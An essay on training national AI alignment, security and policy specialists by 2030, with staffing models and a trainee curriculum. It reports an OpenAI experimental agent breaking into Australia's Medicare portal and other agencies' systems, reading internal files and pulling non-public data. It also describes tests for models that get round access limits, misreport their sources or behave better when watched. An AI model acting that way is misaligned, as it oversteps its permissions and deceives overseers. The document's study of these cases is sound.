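# How a country can train specialists in AI alignment, security and policy before 2030

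## What these specialists do and why a state might train its own

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, search the web and operate other computers with little human involvement. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable ones. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that this puts most leading developers outside the reach of UK law. Other governments are in the same position. They still have to decide what to permit and how to respond when a system does damage, and for that they need people who understand how the systems work.

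A country can try to train its own specialists in AI alignment, security and policy, and a programme that starts in 2027 has three years before 2030. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and testing what harm they could do or enable. AI policy means writing, applying and advising on the rules, standards and international agreements that govern AI. A specialist in any of these fields is someone who can do the work without close supervision, so finishing a course is not enough to make someone a specialist.

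### A working task from each occupation

Suppose an alignment researcher wants to find out whether a model deceives its users about how it did a job. She builds a sealed copy of a small computer network and asks the model a question whose answer is on a server that denies it access. She leaves a flaw in the server that would let the model get round the restriction. The model runs the task several hundred times while software logs every command. After each run, she asks the model where it got its figure and compares its reply with the log. If the model got round the restriction and admitted it, she has found a breach of instructions. If it got round the restriction but said the figure came from a public source, she may have found deception. She then repeats the task without the restriction, because a model that still misreports its sources may just be bad at summarising. She also varies the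 signs that the run is a test, because a model may behave better when it detects one.

She then has to work out what failure rates a clean result can rule out. If she finds no deception in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 runs. Models are run far more often in real use than in any test. A 2026 review by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, of its models' past behaviour covered billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). At one failure per million runs, every billion runs would contain a thousand failures, and a 300-run test would almost certainly find none.

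An AI security specialist might have to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The specialist starts by finding every copy, including those in backups and on researchers' own machines, and deletes the ones nobody needs. She encrypts the rest so that only approved hardware can load them, and requires two people to approve any export. Capping outgoing traffic also helps, because the weights are much larger than the answers sent to users. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief would need more than eleven days to copy it out at one megabyte a second, which gives the people monitoring the network a fair chance of noticing. Colleagues then try to steal the weights, and any weaknesses they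 exploit are listed for repair.

People in the same occupation also test what harm a model could do to others. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told Parliament in a letter that this testing covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

A policy specialist might draft an audit rule, which legally requires developers to let outsiders examine their models. The drafter has to decide which companies the rule covers, whether auditors see the training or only the finished model, who picks the auditor, and what happens when the auditor and the company disagree. The British committee's list of ten gaps in UK law can serve as a checklist. The gaps range from undefined thresholds of acceptable risk to the lack of a power to halt a release.

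Australia's parliamentary committee on AI made more detailed proposals, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. The committee wants evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". It also wants to bar regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it had to disclose about an incident. Someone drafting such a rule needs to understand its purpose and its drawback. A company that expects a fine will disclose as little as it can, but under this rule the regulator must gather its own evidence before it can punish anyone.

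### National AI institutes

Governments that employ these specialists often place some of them in a national AI institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and advises the state on it. Britain founded its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. It is a research organisation inside the technology ministry and has more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading systems before and after release, and studies how well safeguards prevent misuse, how reliably systems behave as intended and whether they could evade control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) said the institute had tested more than 30 models since it opened, all in voluntary collaboration with developers. Relying on voluntary collaboration is the main weakness of this arrangement, because it does not guarantee the institute access to the next model. The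 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that the institute is not a regulator.

By early 2025 the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France had also set up bodies of this kind, under various names. Australia's government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, to begin work in early 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates, as a minister told Parliament in an exchange carried by Westminster Brief. Australia belonged to the network for more than a year before its own institute opened, so membership does not always mean that a country has an institute.

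### The Medicare portal

In mid-2026, Australia had a new institute but no AI regulator. The assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, had defended that arrangement in a speech in May, arguing that AI would enter every part of the economy (summarised in MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026)). About six weeks after the speech, an AI agent broke into a government website.

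An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, in this case with internet access. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to use published statistics to find out how much government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Between four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Some reports give the date as 18 June, possibly because it was still that day in America.

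Medicare is Australia's public health insurance, and researchers use the portal to get aggregate figures from Services Australia, the agency responsible for it. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files, retrieved public and non-public statistics, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent reached any patient records.

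Nobody noticed the Medicare incident at the time. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI began searching its older runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message in a daily sweep the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Information Age, working from emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

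Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. It may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised four days later in a statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and again in person at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the hearing, "Our response here was not good enough," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

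### What experts at home could have changed

OpenAI had a record of the incident 54 days after the break-in. It first told someone in Australia 29 days later, and the institute heard nine days after that.

Australian specialists could not have stopped the agent from acting, because it ran on OpenAI's computers, in training that no Australian official had a right to inspect. Britain has a much older institute but no such right either, and controls on internal training are among the committee's ten gaps. In Australia, ordinary maintenance was the likelier remedy. The portal was a dated legacy system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government had already issued an advisory telling agencies to replace or isolate old technology, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. In the same advisory, it said agencies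 did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The national auditor, ANAO, has rated Services Australia's handling of cyber incidents only "partly effective", and Kwon himself called the breach "not super sophisticated". On this evidence, the salary of one AI specialist would have done more good in early 2026 if it had been spent on retiring the portal.

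OpenAI was responsible for the 29-day delay. If the law had required it to report within, say, 72 hours of discovery, the Australian government would have known by 15 August. Such a law needs a competent drafter, who sets the deadline from discovery, because a company can take as long as it likes to finish investigating, and names an office that is staffed at night. Even without a law, a known contact at the institute might have helped. Kwon said his colleagues saw a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Whether they would have called the institute is a guess.

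Specialists could have made the clearest difference to the last nine days, but only if somebody had told them. The email did not go to Australia's institute. Someone at Services Australia who understood that the intruder was a company's own model, and that it had probably accessed other agencies' systems too, would have had good reason to raise the alarm on the first day. That would have taken one trained person on the team that handles the inbox and a rule about whom to call, rather than a larger institute.

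OpenAI's statements also needed checking. In its email of 10 September, the company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. The statement that IT-Online reproduced at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or used the word differently. The account of the agents' contact with three other agencies' websites changed too. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles first described that contact as "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that a crime statistics system in New South Wales had returned configuration data and operational logs, and that in Victoria agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. Ministers had reassured the public before this fuller account was out. The need to check such statements is the strongest argument for domestic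 expertise in this case, because the questions concerned Australian servers and access rules, and foreign bodies had little reason to ask them.

Enforcement raises a harder staffing problem. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a regulator with power to impose penalties, while the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reported that the announcement set out no deadlines or penalties and did not define an out-of-control model. The government will need people to write these rules and defend them against the companies' lawyers. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked the head of the Australian Computer Society. The question was fair, although he has an interest in the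 answer because his members would fill many of the posts.

The argument that specialists help a country negotiate has less evidence behind it. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* holds that domestic research capability makes a country a stronger partner when it seeks access to the best models, though the Academy was asking for research funding at the time. Britain's experience offers some support. Its institute gets models before release although no law requires companies to share them, and the companies plausibly do so partly because they get skilled testing in return. But they may equally want good relations with a government that oversees a large market, which a small country cannot offer.

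### Disclosure, hired evaluators and an ally's institute

A government can get much of this knowledge without training anyone. The cheapest way is to rely on what companies disclose, and this worked better after the scandal. OpenAI put alarms on its training runs, told the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours, and said it would support mandatory disclosure. A small country should rely on disclosure to discover incidents like the Medicare one, because the developer holds the logs. Disclosure works best when the law requires it, whether that law is the country's own or that of a larger market whose notices the country also receives.

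A lack of disclosures does not prove that there were no breaches. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the Sydney hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. That may well be true, but the committee had only the company's word for it. Disclosure is also a bad basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. British MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

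Outside evaluators suit occasional, well-defined jobs, such as testing one system before a hospital buys it or trying to break into a portal. A country that needs two or three such tests a year should contract them out. Once the tests become routine or involve state secrets, it should employ its own people. The British inquiry also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, so paying them does not guarantee that they can examine the model. The buyer still needs at least one person who can write the brief and tell a thorough report from a thin one.

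For testing models before release, an ally's institute is the better choice for almost any small country. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon does not depend on which government tests it, and repeating the test in every country wastes the time of scarce specialists. Australia's parliamentary committee took a similar view when it suggested that companies training abroad could meet its requirements through the network of institutes. The arrangement works only while the ally shares results fully and on time and keeps its own access to the models. It also doesn't cover purely local matters, such as how a model behaves in a minority language or what it can reach through a neglected government server, and an ally cannot decide how much risk another country's citizens should bear.

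A small country that uses all three still needs some specialists of its own to handle incident reports from companies, read the ally's findings critically, and write and enforce the law. It needs a much smaller staff than Britain's, with more people in security and policy than in alignment research. The case for training alignment researchers is stronger if the country wants to contribute its own tests to the network, or to judge an ally's methods as well as read its conclusions, than if it only wants to respond to incidents.

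### Why the end of 2029 matters

Some kinds of training take longer than governments are taking to pass AI laws. Australia's government intends to put its AI standards to parliament in 2027, and a regulator will need competent staff soon after they pass. A hypothetical country might start 2027 with 20 specialists and want 90 by the end of 2029. A four-year doctorate that begins in September 2027 ends in 2031, so new doctoral students would not graduate in time to count towards the 90. An experienced security engineer or government lawyer already has half of what the job requires and could be useful well before the deadline. If the country spends 2027 deciding what it wants its specialists to do, it loses a third of its time, and the slower training routes that could have met the deadline no longer can.

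## Estimating how many people a country needs, and of what kind

A government that wants 90 specialists should be able to explain what each of them will do. It is better to start with the duties that laws and institutions create, estimate the work in each, and then ask how fast the country can produce the specialists. Many plans start instead from a total, which a ministry gets by copying another country's institute or dividing a budget by a salary. That total doesn't show which posts to fill or whom to train.

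### Duties that create work

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that creates such work. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the act against providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The office can demand access to a model, order safety measures and withdraw it from the European market, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue. For the most advanced models, officials have to check how developers handle four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, cyber-attacks, and mass manipulation of the public.

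The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In the first, the office asked developers about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the second, which mostly concerned copyright, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Alignment and security specialists have to judge the answers to the first set, but a copyright lawyer can handle most of the second, so a planner who counted every task under the AI Act as specialist work would train too many people.

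Staffing needs also depend on which authority is responsible for enforcement. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole Union, and national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. A member state therefore needs people who can inspect, say, a recruitment tool or a system that ranks hospital patients by urgency, but it doesn't need its own team to enforce the act against the newest American model.

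American states are creating related work. Rodriguez notes in *It's still up to us in 2027* that California already requires the biggest AI companies to report publicly how they manage risks such as cyber-attacks and bioweapons. California also provides for a registry of auditors, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and New York has its own law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act. Most of the new jobs created by independent audits are in audit firms, so the state itself needs only a few people who can judge whether an auditor is competent. American audit firms will recruit from the same small pool of specialists as other countries.

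### From a duty to a post

The EU gave its AI Act enforcement unit wide powers but few staff. Stan (2026) put the unit at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and tportal put it at 37. AsiaOne reported 38 "additional" people in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, probably the same team. Dagens PS reported in *EU blir världens AI-polis* that the whole AI Office has about 145 employees, and that supervising the most powerful models alone will probably take more than 150. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

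Whether 36 is too few depends on what the EU wants the unit to do. AI Founders expects a team of that size to act selectively, mostly when someone complains. Regularly inspecting every large developer would take far more people. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not devote all its enforcement effort to cybersecurity and loss of control. Each additional risk that officials actively check requires more staff, so a government has to decide how thorough to be before it can calculate a headcount.

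A country can estimate the posts it needs by multiplying the number of cases a year by the working days each one takes, then dividing by about 200, the number of working days one person has left in a year after holidays, training and meetings. Suppose the example country wants to test 12 models a year for how they behave in its own language and on its own government systems. If a team of five spends ten weeks on each model, that is 250 working days per model and 3,000 a year, or 15 posts.

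Duties with a deadline need a different calculation, in which the size of the team depends on how the reporting rule is drafted. If the law requires someone to read incident reports at any hour, the country must staff one desk for 8,760 hours a year. A full-time employee works about 1,600 hours, so the desk takes six people. If the law lets a duty officer sleep at home with a phone, the same six can do other work during the day, and the country saves most of those posts.

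The table below applies this reasoning to the example country. All the figures are invented, but they add up to the target of 90, and a real government could replace them one at a time.

| Work | Alignment | Security | Policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving and investigating incident reports, day and night | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Testing models in the national language and on government systems | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
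| Enforcing the AI law against companies | 2 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Checking AI used by hospitals, tax offices and other public bodies | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Advising ministers, drafting rules and negotiating abroad | 2 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Teaching and supervising in universities | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Research and new tests for the international network | 16 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| **Total** | **35** | **30** | **25** | **90** |

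The 19 research posts are the easiest to cut, since no law requires them. Without them the country would need 71 specialists: 19 in alignment, 27 in security and 25 in policy.

Governments can struggle to fill the posts they approve. The EU's unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2025, tportal reports, and Dagens PS blames slow recruitment largely on rigid pay scales that cannot match private salaries. By October 2026 the Commission was being criticised over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A plan therefore has to cover both how many posts the law creates and where the people to fill them will come from.

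### How many such people exist

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most recent count, estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety. Roughly 600 did technical work, including alignment research and model testing, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The analyst listed every organisation he could find, estimated from its website how many staff worked on the subject, and added up the results. His estimate for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of about 40% a year, though some of the increase may come from a more complete list.

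The margin of error is wide. Readers who worked at the listed organisations told him that some of his counts were too low and others too high. He counted ten technical people at one research centre, but a member put the figure at about 18. He counted 25 at another, but someone who worked there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The list gives Britain's AI Security Institute 75 people, although the institute now has more than 100 technical staff alone. It also omits Chinese groups and university researchers who do similar work under another name. Since most of these errors are omissions, the true total was probably higher than 1,100.

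MATS Research, which runs a research training programme for AI safety, paid for a new map of the field in spring 2026. The contractor who compiled it explains in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) why even a careful count goes wrong. The same names appeared at several organisations, often because a funder had taken advisory roles at the groups he supported. Contractors are hard to count, and the compiler noted that he was missing from the data himself. Some charities devote only a fraction of their effort to AI. The contractor left the totals for MATS to publish.

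A rough figure is enough for a national plan. The example country's 90 specialists would equal about 8% of the field's 2025 count. Twelve countries with the same target would together need almost as many people as the whole field had that year, so countries that start late can't count on hiring from abroad.

### Many beginners and few people to train them

The supply of newcomers looks healthy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring over roughly three years, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice as many people as were counted in the entire field in 2025. These fellowships are short, usually paid periods of research under a mentor, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

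Employers nonetheless say they can't find the people they need. Late in 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. Those from technical organisations said they were short of senior people who could supervise others. One senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so an organisation that grows too quickly overwhelms its supervisors. Employers therefore hire people who already need little supervision, and promising beginners have nobody to train them. The interviewees also thought that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work without close guidance.

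METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has 35 staff and also has trouble hiring, despite offering up to $503,000 a year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the money to grow several times over but can't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. LinkedIn says that hiring demand for AI safety jobs grew by 91% in a year, according to 세계일보's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, but its category is broad and includes people who build safety features into ordinary products.

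This evidence is weaker than the number of sources suggests. MATS calls its study a synthesis of interview impressions. It chose the organisations itself, only a few of the interviews concerned governance, and its main work is training researchers. The 2026 review relies heavily on MATS for everything except grant-making, as its writer acknowledges, and he or she had been in the field for only four months. METR is more independent because its business is testing models, but it is one employer with unusually high standards. Barnes also spoke of researchers in general, so only MATS and the review support the claim that supervisors are scarce, and neither estimates the size of the shortage. A country should check the claim against its own vacancies before spending much to train supervisors.

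Hiring practices may also cause part of the shortage. The review found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, and it argues that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Programmes with thousands of applicants give each one very little time. Some larger organisations told MATS that they had the capacity to take on more people but were prevented by internal headcount limits. A government that selected more carefully, and funded both training places and later posts from one budget, could probably find good people whom these programmes turned away.

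Managers are scarce as well. The review singles out research managers, who plan projects and look after the people doing them, and senior operations staff, without whom an organisation cannot grow. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 report for MATS by yams, Jones and colleagues, drew on 31 interviews and found that organisations began to feel the need for research managers at around 20 staff. The example country's programme starts at that size. The report also found that management skills are common in the wider job market and that organisations often successfully hired managers with little background in AI safety. Public laboratories and hospital research departments are therefore sensible places to look for research managers. In line with this approach, the European Commission put its enforcement unit under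 a long-serving official who has a doctorate in neuroscience but has never worked directly on AI safety.

The review found very few programmes that train people for AI security, although it cites an analysis of the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in which nearly half of the posts at AI laboratories required information-security skills. A handful of programmes have since appeared, including a paid fellowship for senior security professionals that cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) added in November. Most countries already employ security engineers, so a national programme could add people fastest in this occupation.

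A small country can hope to recruit alignment researchers abroad, but it will have to train nearly all of its policy specialists at home. The review's rough guess is that 15 to 20 fellowships train a few hundred policy people a year, and the MATS interviewees thought candidates most lacked knowledge of how government works. Someone who has learned how Washington drafts a rule has only some of the knowledge that a job in another capital requires. Government posts can also depend on citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

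The field may underestimate how many engineers could be retrained. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) looks for them in IT consultancies, which together employ millions of people. The researchers sampled consultancies worldwide that work on machine learning, estimated from LinkedIn profiles how many staff could do research, and then tested ability in a work trial lasting several days. A government could run the same search at home for little money to find out how many candidates the country has, but each candidate would still need a supervisor.

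### A headcount model

Three rules are enough to show how the number of supervisors limits growth. Supervisors count as specialists, and training takes one year.

Specialists next year = (1 − attrition) × specialists now + placement rate × trainees

Trainees ≤ 3 × supervisors

Supervisors next year = (1 − attrition) × supervisors now + 10% × other specialists

Attrition is the share of specialists who leave the country's public-interest posts each year, and the placement rate is the share of trainees who take such a post after training. Under the last rule, one in ten of the specialists who are not yet experienced enough to supervise becomes so each year.

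For illustration, the example country starts 2027 with 20 specialists, including 6 supervisors, and has 15% attrition and a 60% placement rate. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, but a national programme should expect a lower figure because it counts only people who take its own posts. The limit of three trainees per supervisor is also a judgement, since the MATS interviewees said that a limit exists but didn't agree on a number.

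In the first year, six supervisors take on 18 people, and 60% of the trainees, or 10.8, take a post. Of the original 20 specialists, 17 stay, so the year ends with 27.8 specialists. Of the six supervisors, 5.1 remain, and 10% of the other 14 specialists become supervisors, which makes 6.5. These figures are averages, so they include fractions of a person.

The country then repeats the calculation for 2028 and 2029. The table also shows what happens if it recruits ten supervisors abroad at the start of 2027 and so begins with 30 specialists and 16 supervisors.

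| | Trainees | Specialists at year end | Supervisors at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own supervisors only** | | | |
| 2027 | 18 | 28 | 6.5 |
| 2028 | 20 | 35 | 7.7 |
| 2029 | 23 | 44 | 9.3 |
| **With ten recruited abroad** | | | |
| 2027 | 48 | 54 | 15.0 |
| 2028 | 45 | 73 | 16.7 |
| 2029 | 50 | 92 | 19.8 |

If the country relies only on its own supervisors, it gets less than half of the way to its target. A bigger training budget wouldn't help, because every supervisor already has three trainees. Even if every trainee took a post, the total at the end of 2029 would be only 67. The country could reach 90 without recruits only if every trainee took a post and nobody left for three years.

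Ten recruits add 48 people to the final total. About six are recruits who are still there at the end of 2029, and the other 42 are people the country could not otherwise have trained. This is the best argument for paying a supervisor a lot, provided that her contract obliges her to supervise, because if she spends her time on her own research the country gains only one specialist.

The result depends heavily on attrition and placement. The next table shows the result when only one of them changes from its original value.

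| | Own supervisors only, end of 2029 | With ten recruited abroad, end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values (attrition 15%, placement 60%) | 44 | 92 |
| Attrition 10% | 49 | 104 |
| Attrition 25% | 34 | 72 |
| Placement rate 40% | 33 | 66 |
| Placement rate 80% | 55 | 119 |

The plan with recruits has almost no margin. It still reaches 90 if attrition is 16%, but falls to 88 at 17%. The plan without recruits falls short at every value tested here.

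In the model, giving each supervisor four trainees instead of three raises the total for the plan with recruits to 119. Raising the placement rate from 60% to 80% would have the same effect, because the number of new specialists depends on the two figures multiplied together. But if each trainee gets less attention as a result and the placement rate drops to 45%, the gain disappears, so the change is worth testing with a few supervisors before applying it to all of them.

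### What the model omits

The most serious omission from this calculation is each supervisor's field, since an alignment researcher cannot teach a lawyer to draft an audit rule. If only two of the 16 supervisors worked in security, that field could take six trainees a year and gain fewer than four specialists from them, far too few for a target of 30, even if the overall total looked sufficient. The country should run the calculation separately for alignment, security and policy, and choose its ten recruits to strengthen the weakest field.

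In the model, all ten recruits start in January 2027, each with three trainees. If they start a year later, the total at the end of 2029 is 82. Every trainee in the model also trains for one year, although training routes differ widely in length. Someone who finishes in December 2027 can be teaching others a year later, which is optimistic for research but perhaps reasonable for a lawyer with 15 years' experience.

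Supervision also takes time away from other work. The duties table makes no allowance for this, although about 20 of the 90 people would be supervising up to three trainees each at the end of 2029. If supervision takes a third of their time, the country loses the equivalent of almost seven posts. It can accept this loss during the years of growth or raise its target.

Chance also matters in a group this small. Even if every parameter were exactly right, in some years more people would leave than expected and fewer trainees would accept posts. If each person decided independently, the final total would typically differ from 92 by six or more, and the country would fall short of 90 at least a third of the time. A government that has promised parliament 90 people should therefore plan for about 100.

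The estimate also leaves out the effect of AI itself, which is harder to predict than the other omissions. The MATS interviewees expected AI systems to take over more of the technical tasks that junior people carry out. They thought demand for those people would fall within two to five years, while demand for people with good judgement would rise. They said that experienced engineers already get more out of AI tools than juniors, who too often accept bad code. Nobody has checked systematically how well the forecasts from the 2024 interviews held up, so a country shouldn't cut its target because of this one. If the forecast proves right, fewer than 15 posts might be enough to test 12 models a year, but they would need people more senior than a year's training can produce.

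## Training alignment researchers through supervised projects

The example country wants 35 alignment specialists by the end of 2029, more than in either security or policy. The hard part of alignment research is deciding what to test and whether to believe the result. People learn that by doing research while someone experienced checks it, not from lectures alone. The headcount model includes one year for training. A year is enough for someone who can already program and knows some university mathematics, if she spends part of it on work she planned herself.

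### One trainee's year

A trainee's year could consist of six weeks of foundations, six weeks reproducing a published result, a 14-week supervised project and a 26-week extension, followed by a job.

The country can model its foundational training on ARENA, a five-week course in London. Participants in May and June 2026 began with the basics of neural networks, the layered mathematical functions inside modern AI systems, and of PyTorch, a standard software library for building them. In the second week they built a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and learned how to study what happens inside one. The third week covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and how developers use it to shape a chatbot's behaviour. The fourth covered evaluations, tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Participants spent the last week on their own small projects.

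A national course should add a week of statistics. Some ARENA participants wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance. Others got through only about half of the material on how models work internally, so the extra time would help them too.

ARENA measures progress by asking participants to rate themselves. Their average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations, but these ratings may reflect confidence as much as skill. A practical exam would be a better test. Each trainee could get a small model with several errors planted in its training code, and two days to find and fix them and explain what each one did.

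ARENA participants estimated they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn alone what the program taught in four. They thought the reinforcement learning week saved more than two weeks, but the evaluations week saved less than two days. A country with few teachers should therefore assign them to the hardest material and let trainees study the rest alone. It can also teach the foundations part-time. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week course for people who can't leave a job or a family to join a fellowship overseas.

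Next, the trainee reproduces a result from a published paper. Suppose she picks a method for detecting lies. The paper and its figures are invented here, but the technique, a linear probe, is real and ARENA teaches it. As a language model writes an answer, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers. The researchers asked a model many questions twice, telling it to answer truthfully the first time and to lie the second, and recorded the list from one layer, *x*, for every answer. They then found weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score

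*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

high for lies and low for truthful answers. The probe flags an answer as a lie when *s* exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that it wrongly flags only 1% of truthful answers. On 500 new questions, it caught 92% of the lies.

The trainee rebuilds the probe on a model that anyone can download, and it appears to catch only 72% of the model's lies. After several days of checking, she finds that about a fifth of the time, the model ignored the instruction to lie. She had counted those truthful answers as lies that the probe missed. When she leaves them out, the probe catches 90%.

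Her supervisor doesn't need the figure to match exactly, because AI tools can write most of the code and even a perfect match would prove little about the trainee. He asks her to predict how well the probe would work if she fitted it to the first layer, where the network has done little more than encode the individual words. If she understands the method, she will expect the probe to detect far fewer lies and can explain why.

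For her supervised project, she tests whether the probe also works in the national language. At first it catches only 61% of lies, and she is ready to report that lie detectors fail in that language. At their weekly meeting, her supervisor asks whether the model can answer the questions correctly in that language. If it can't, it gives a wrong answer whatever the instruction, so the wrong answer isn't a lie. She keeps only the 300 questions that the model answers correctly in that language when told to be truthful. On those, the probe catches 78% of lies, compared with 90% for the same questions in English.

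She still has to check whether chance could explain the gap. With detection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and *n* questions in each language, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

With 300 questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is probably real. With 30 questions, it would be 18 points, and the trainee couldn't have drawn any conclusion from the gap. She then refits the probe with examples in the national language, and it catches 88%. This gives the national AI institute a good reason to refit such detectors before relying on them domestically.

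MATS fellows submit a research plan halfway through their project and give a talk at the end, according to *Summer 2026*, the guide to that year's programme. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had former fellows grade the plans, and the median mark was 76 out of 100. A country with few supervisors could do the same once its own training programme has graduates. Each plan should state what result would make the trainee abandon the project.

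In the extension, she chooses the question. She may have noticed that the probe in the original paper could be detecting the instruction to lie, which is in the model's input, rather than the lie itself. To test this, she designs situations in which the model has a reason to lie but nobody tells it to. Her supervisor now meets her every two weeks and leaves the planning to her. At the end, two researchers from outside the project read her code and notes and decide whether she could have done the work without him. They should look for a serious mistake she caught herself, or a dead end she abandoned without being told. If she passes, she joins the institute's team that tests models in the national language.

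### What the existing programmes offer

The country can use existing programs for some stages of training. MATS places its fellows with working researchers for about three months, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) run fellowships in which their own staff mentor the fellows. The table compares these programs with ARENA, using the most recent terms.

| | Length | Selection | Supervision | Stipend | Computing budget | Output |
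|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, then 6–12 months for some | Staged; work tests or interviews for some | At least an hour a week with a mentor, plus a research manager | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work | Research plan and talk |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | Application, coding test, interview | Teaching assistants in the room | Not stated; accommodation provided | Shared equipment | One-week project |
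| Anthropic | 4 months | References, technical assessments, research discussion | Anthropic researchers | $3,850 a week in the US | About $15,000 a month | Usually a paper |
| OpenAI | Almost 5 months | Research ability ahead of credentials; references | OpenAI mentors | Monthly; amount not announced | Computing support and credits for its models | Paper, benchmark or dataset |

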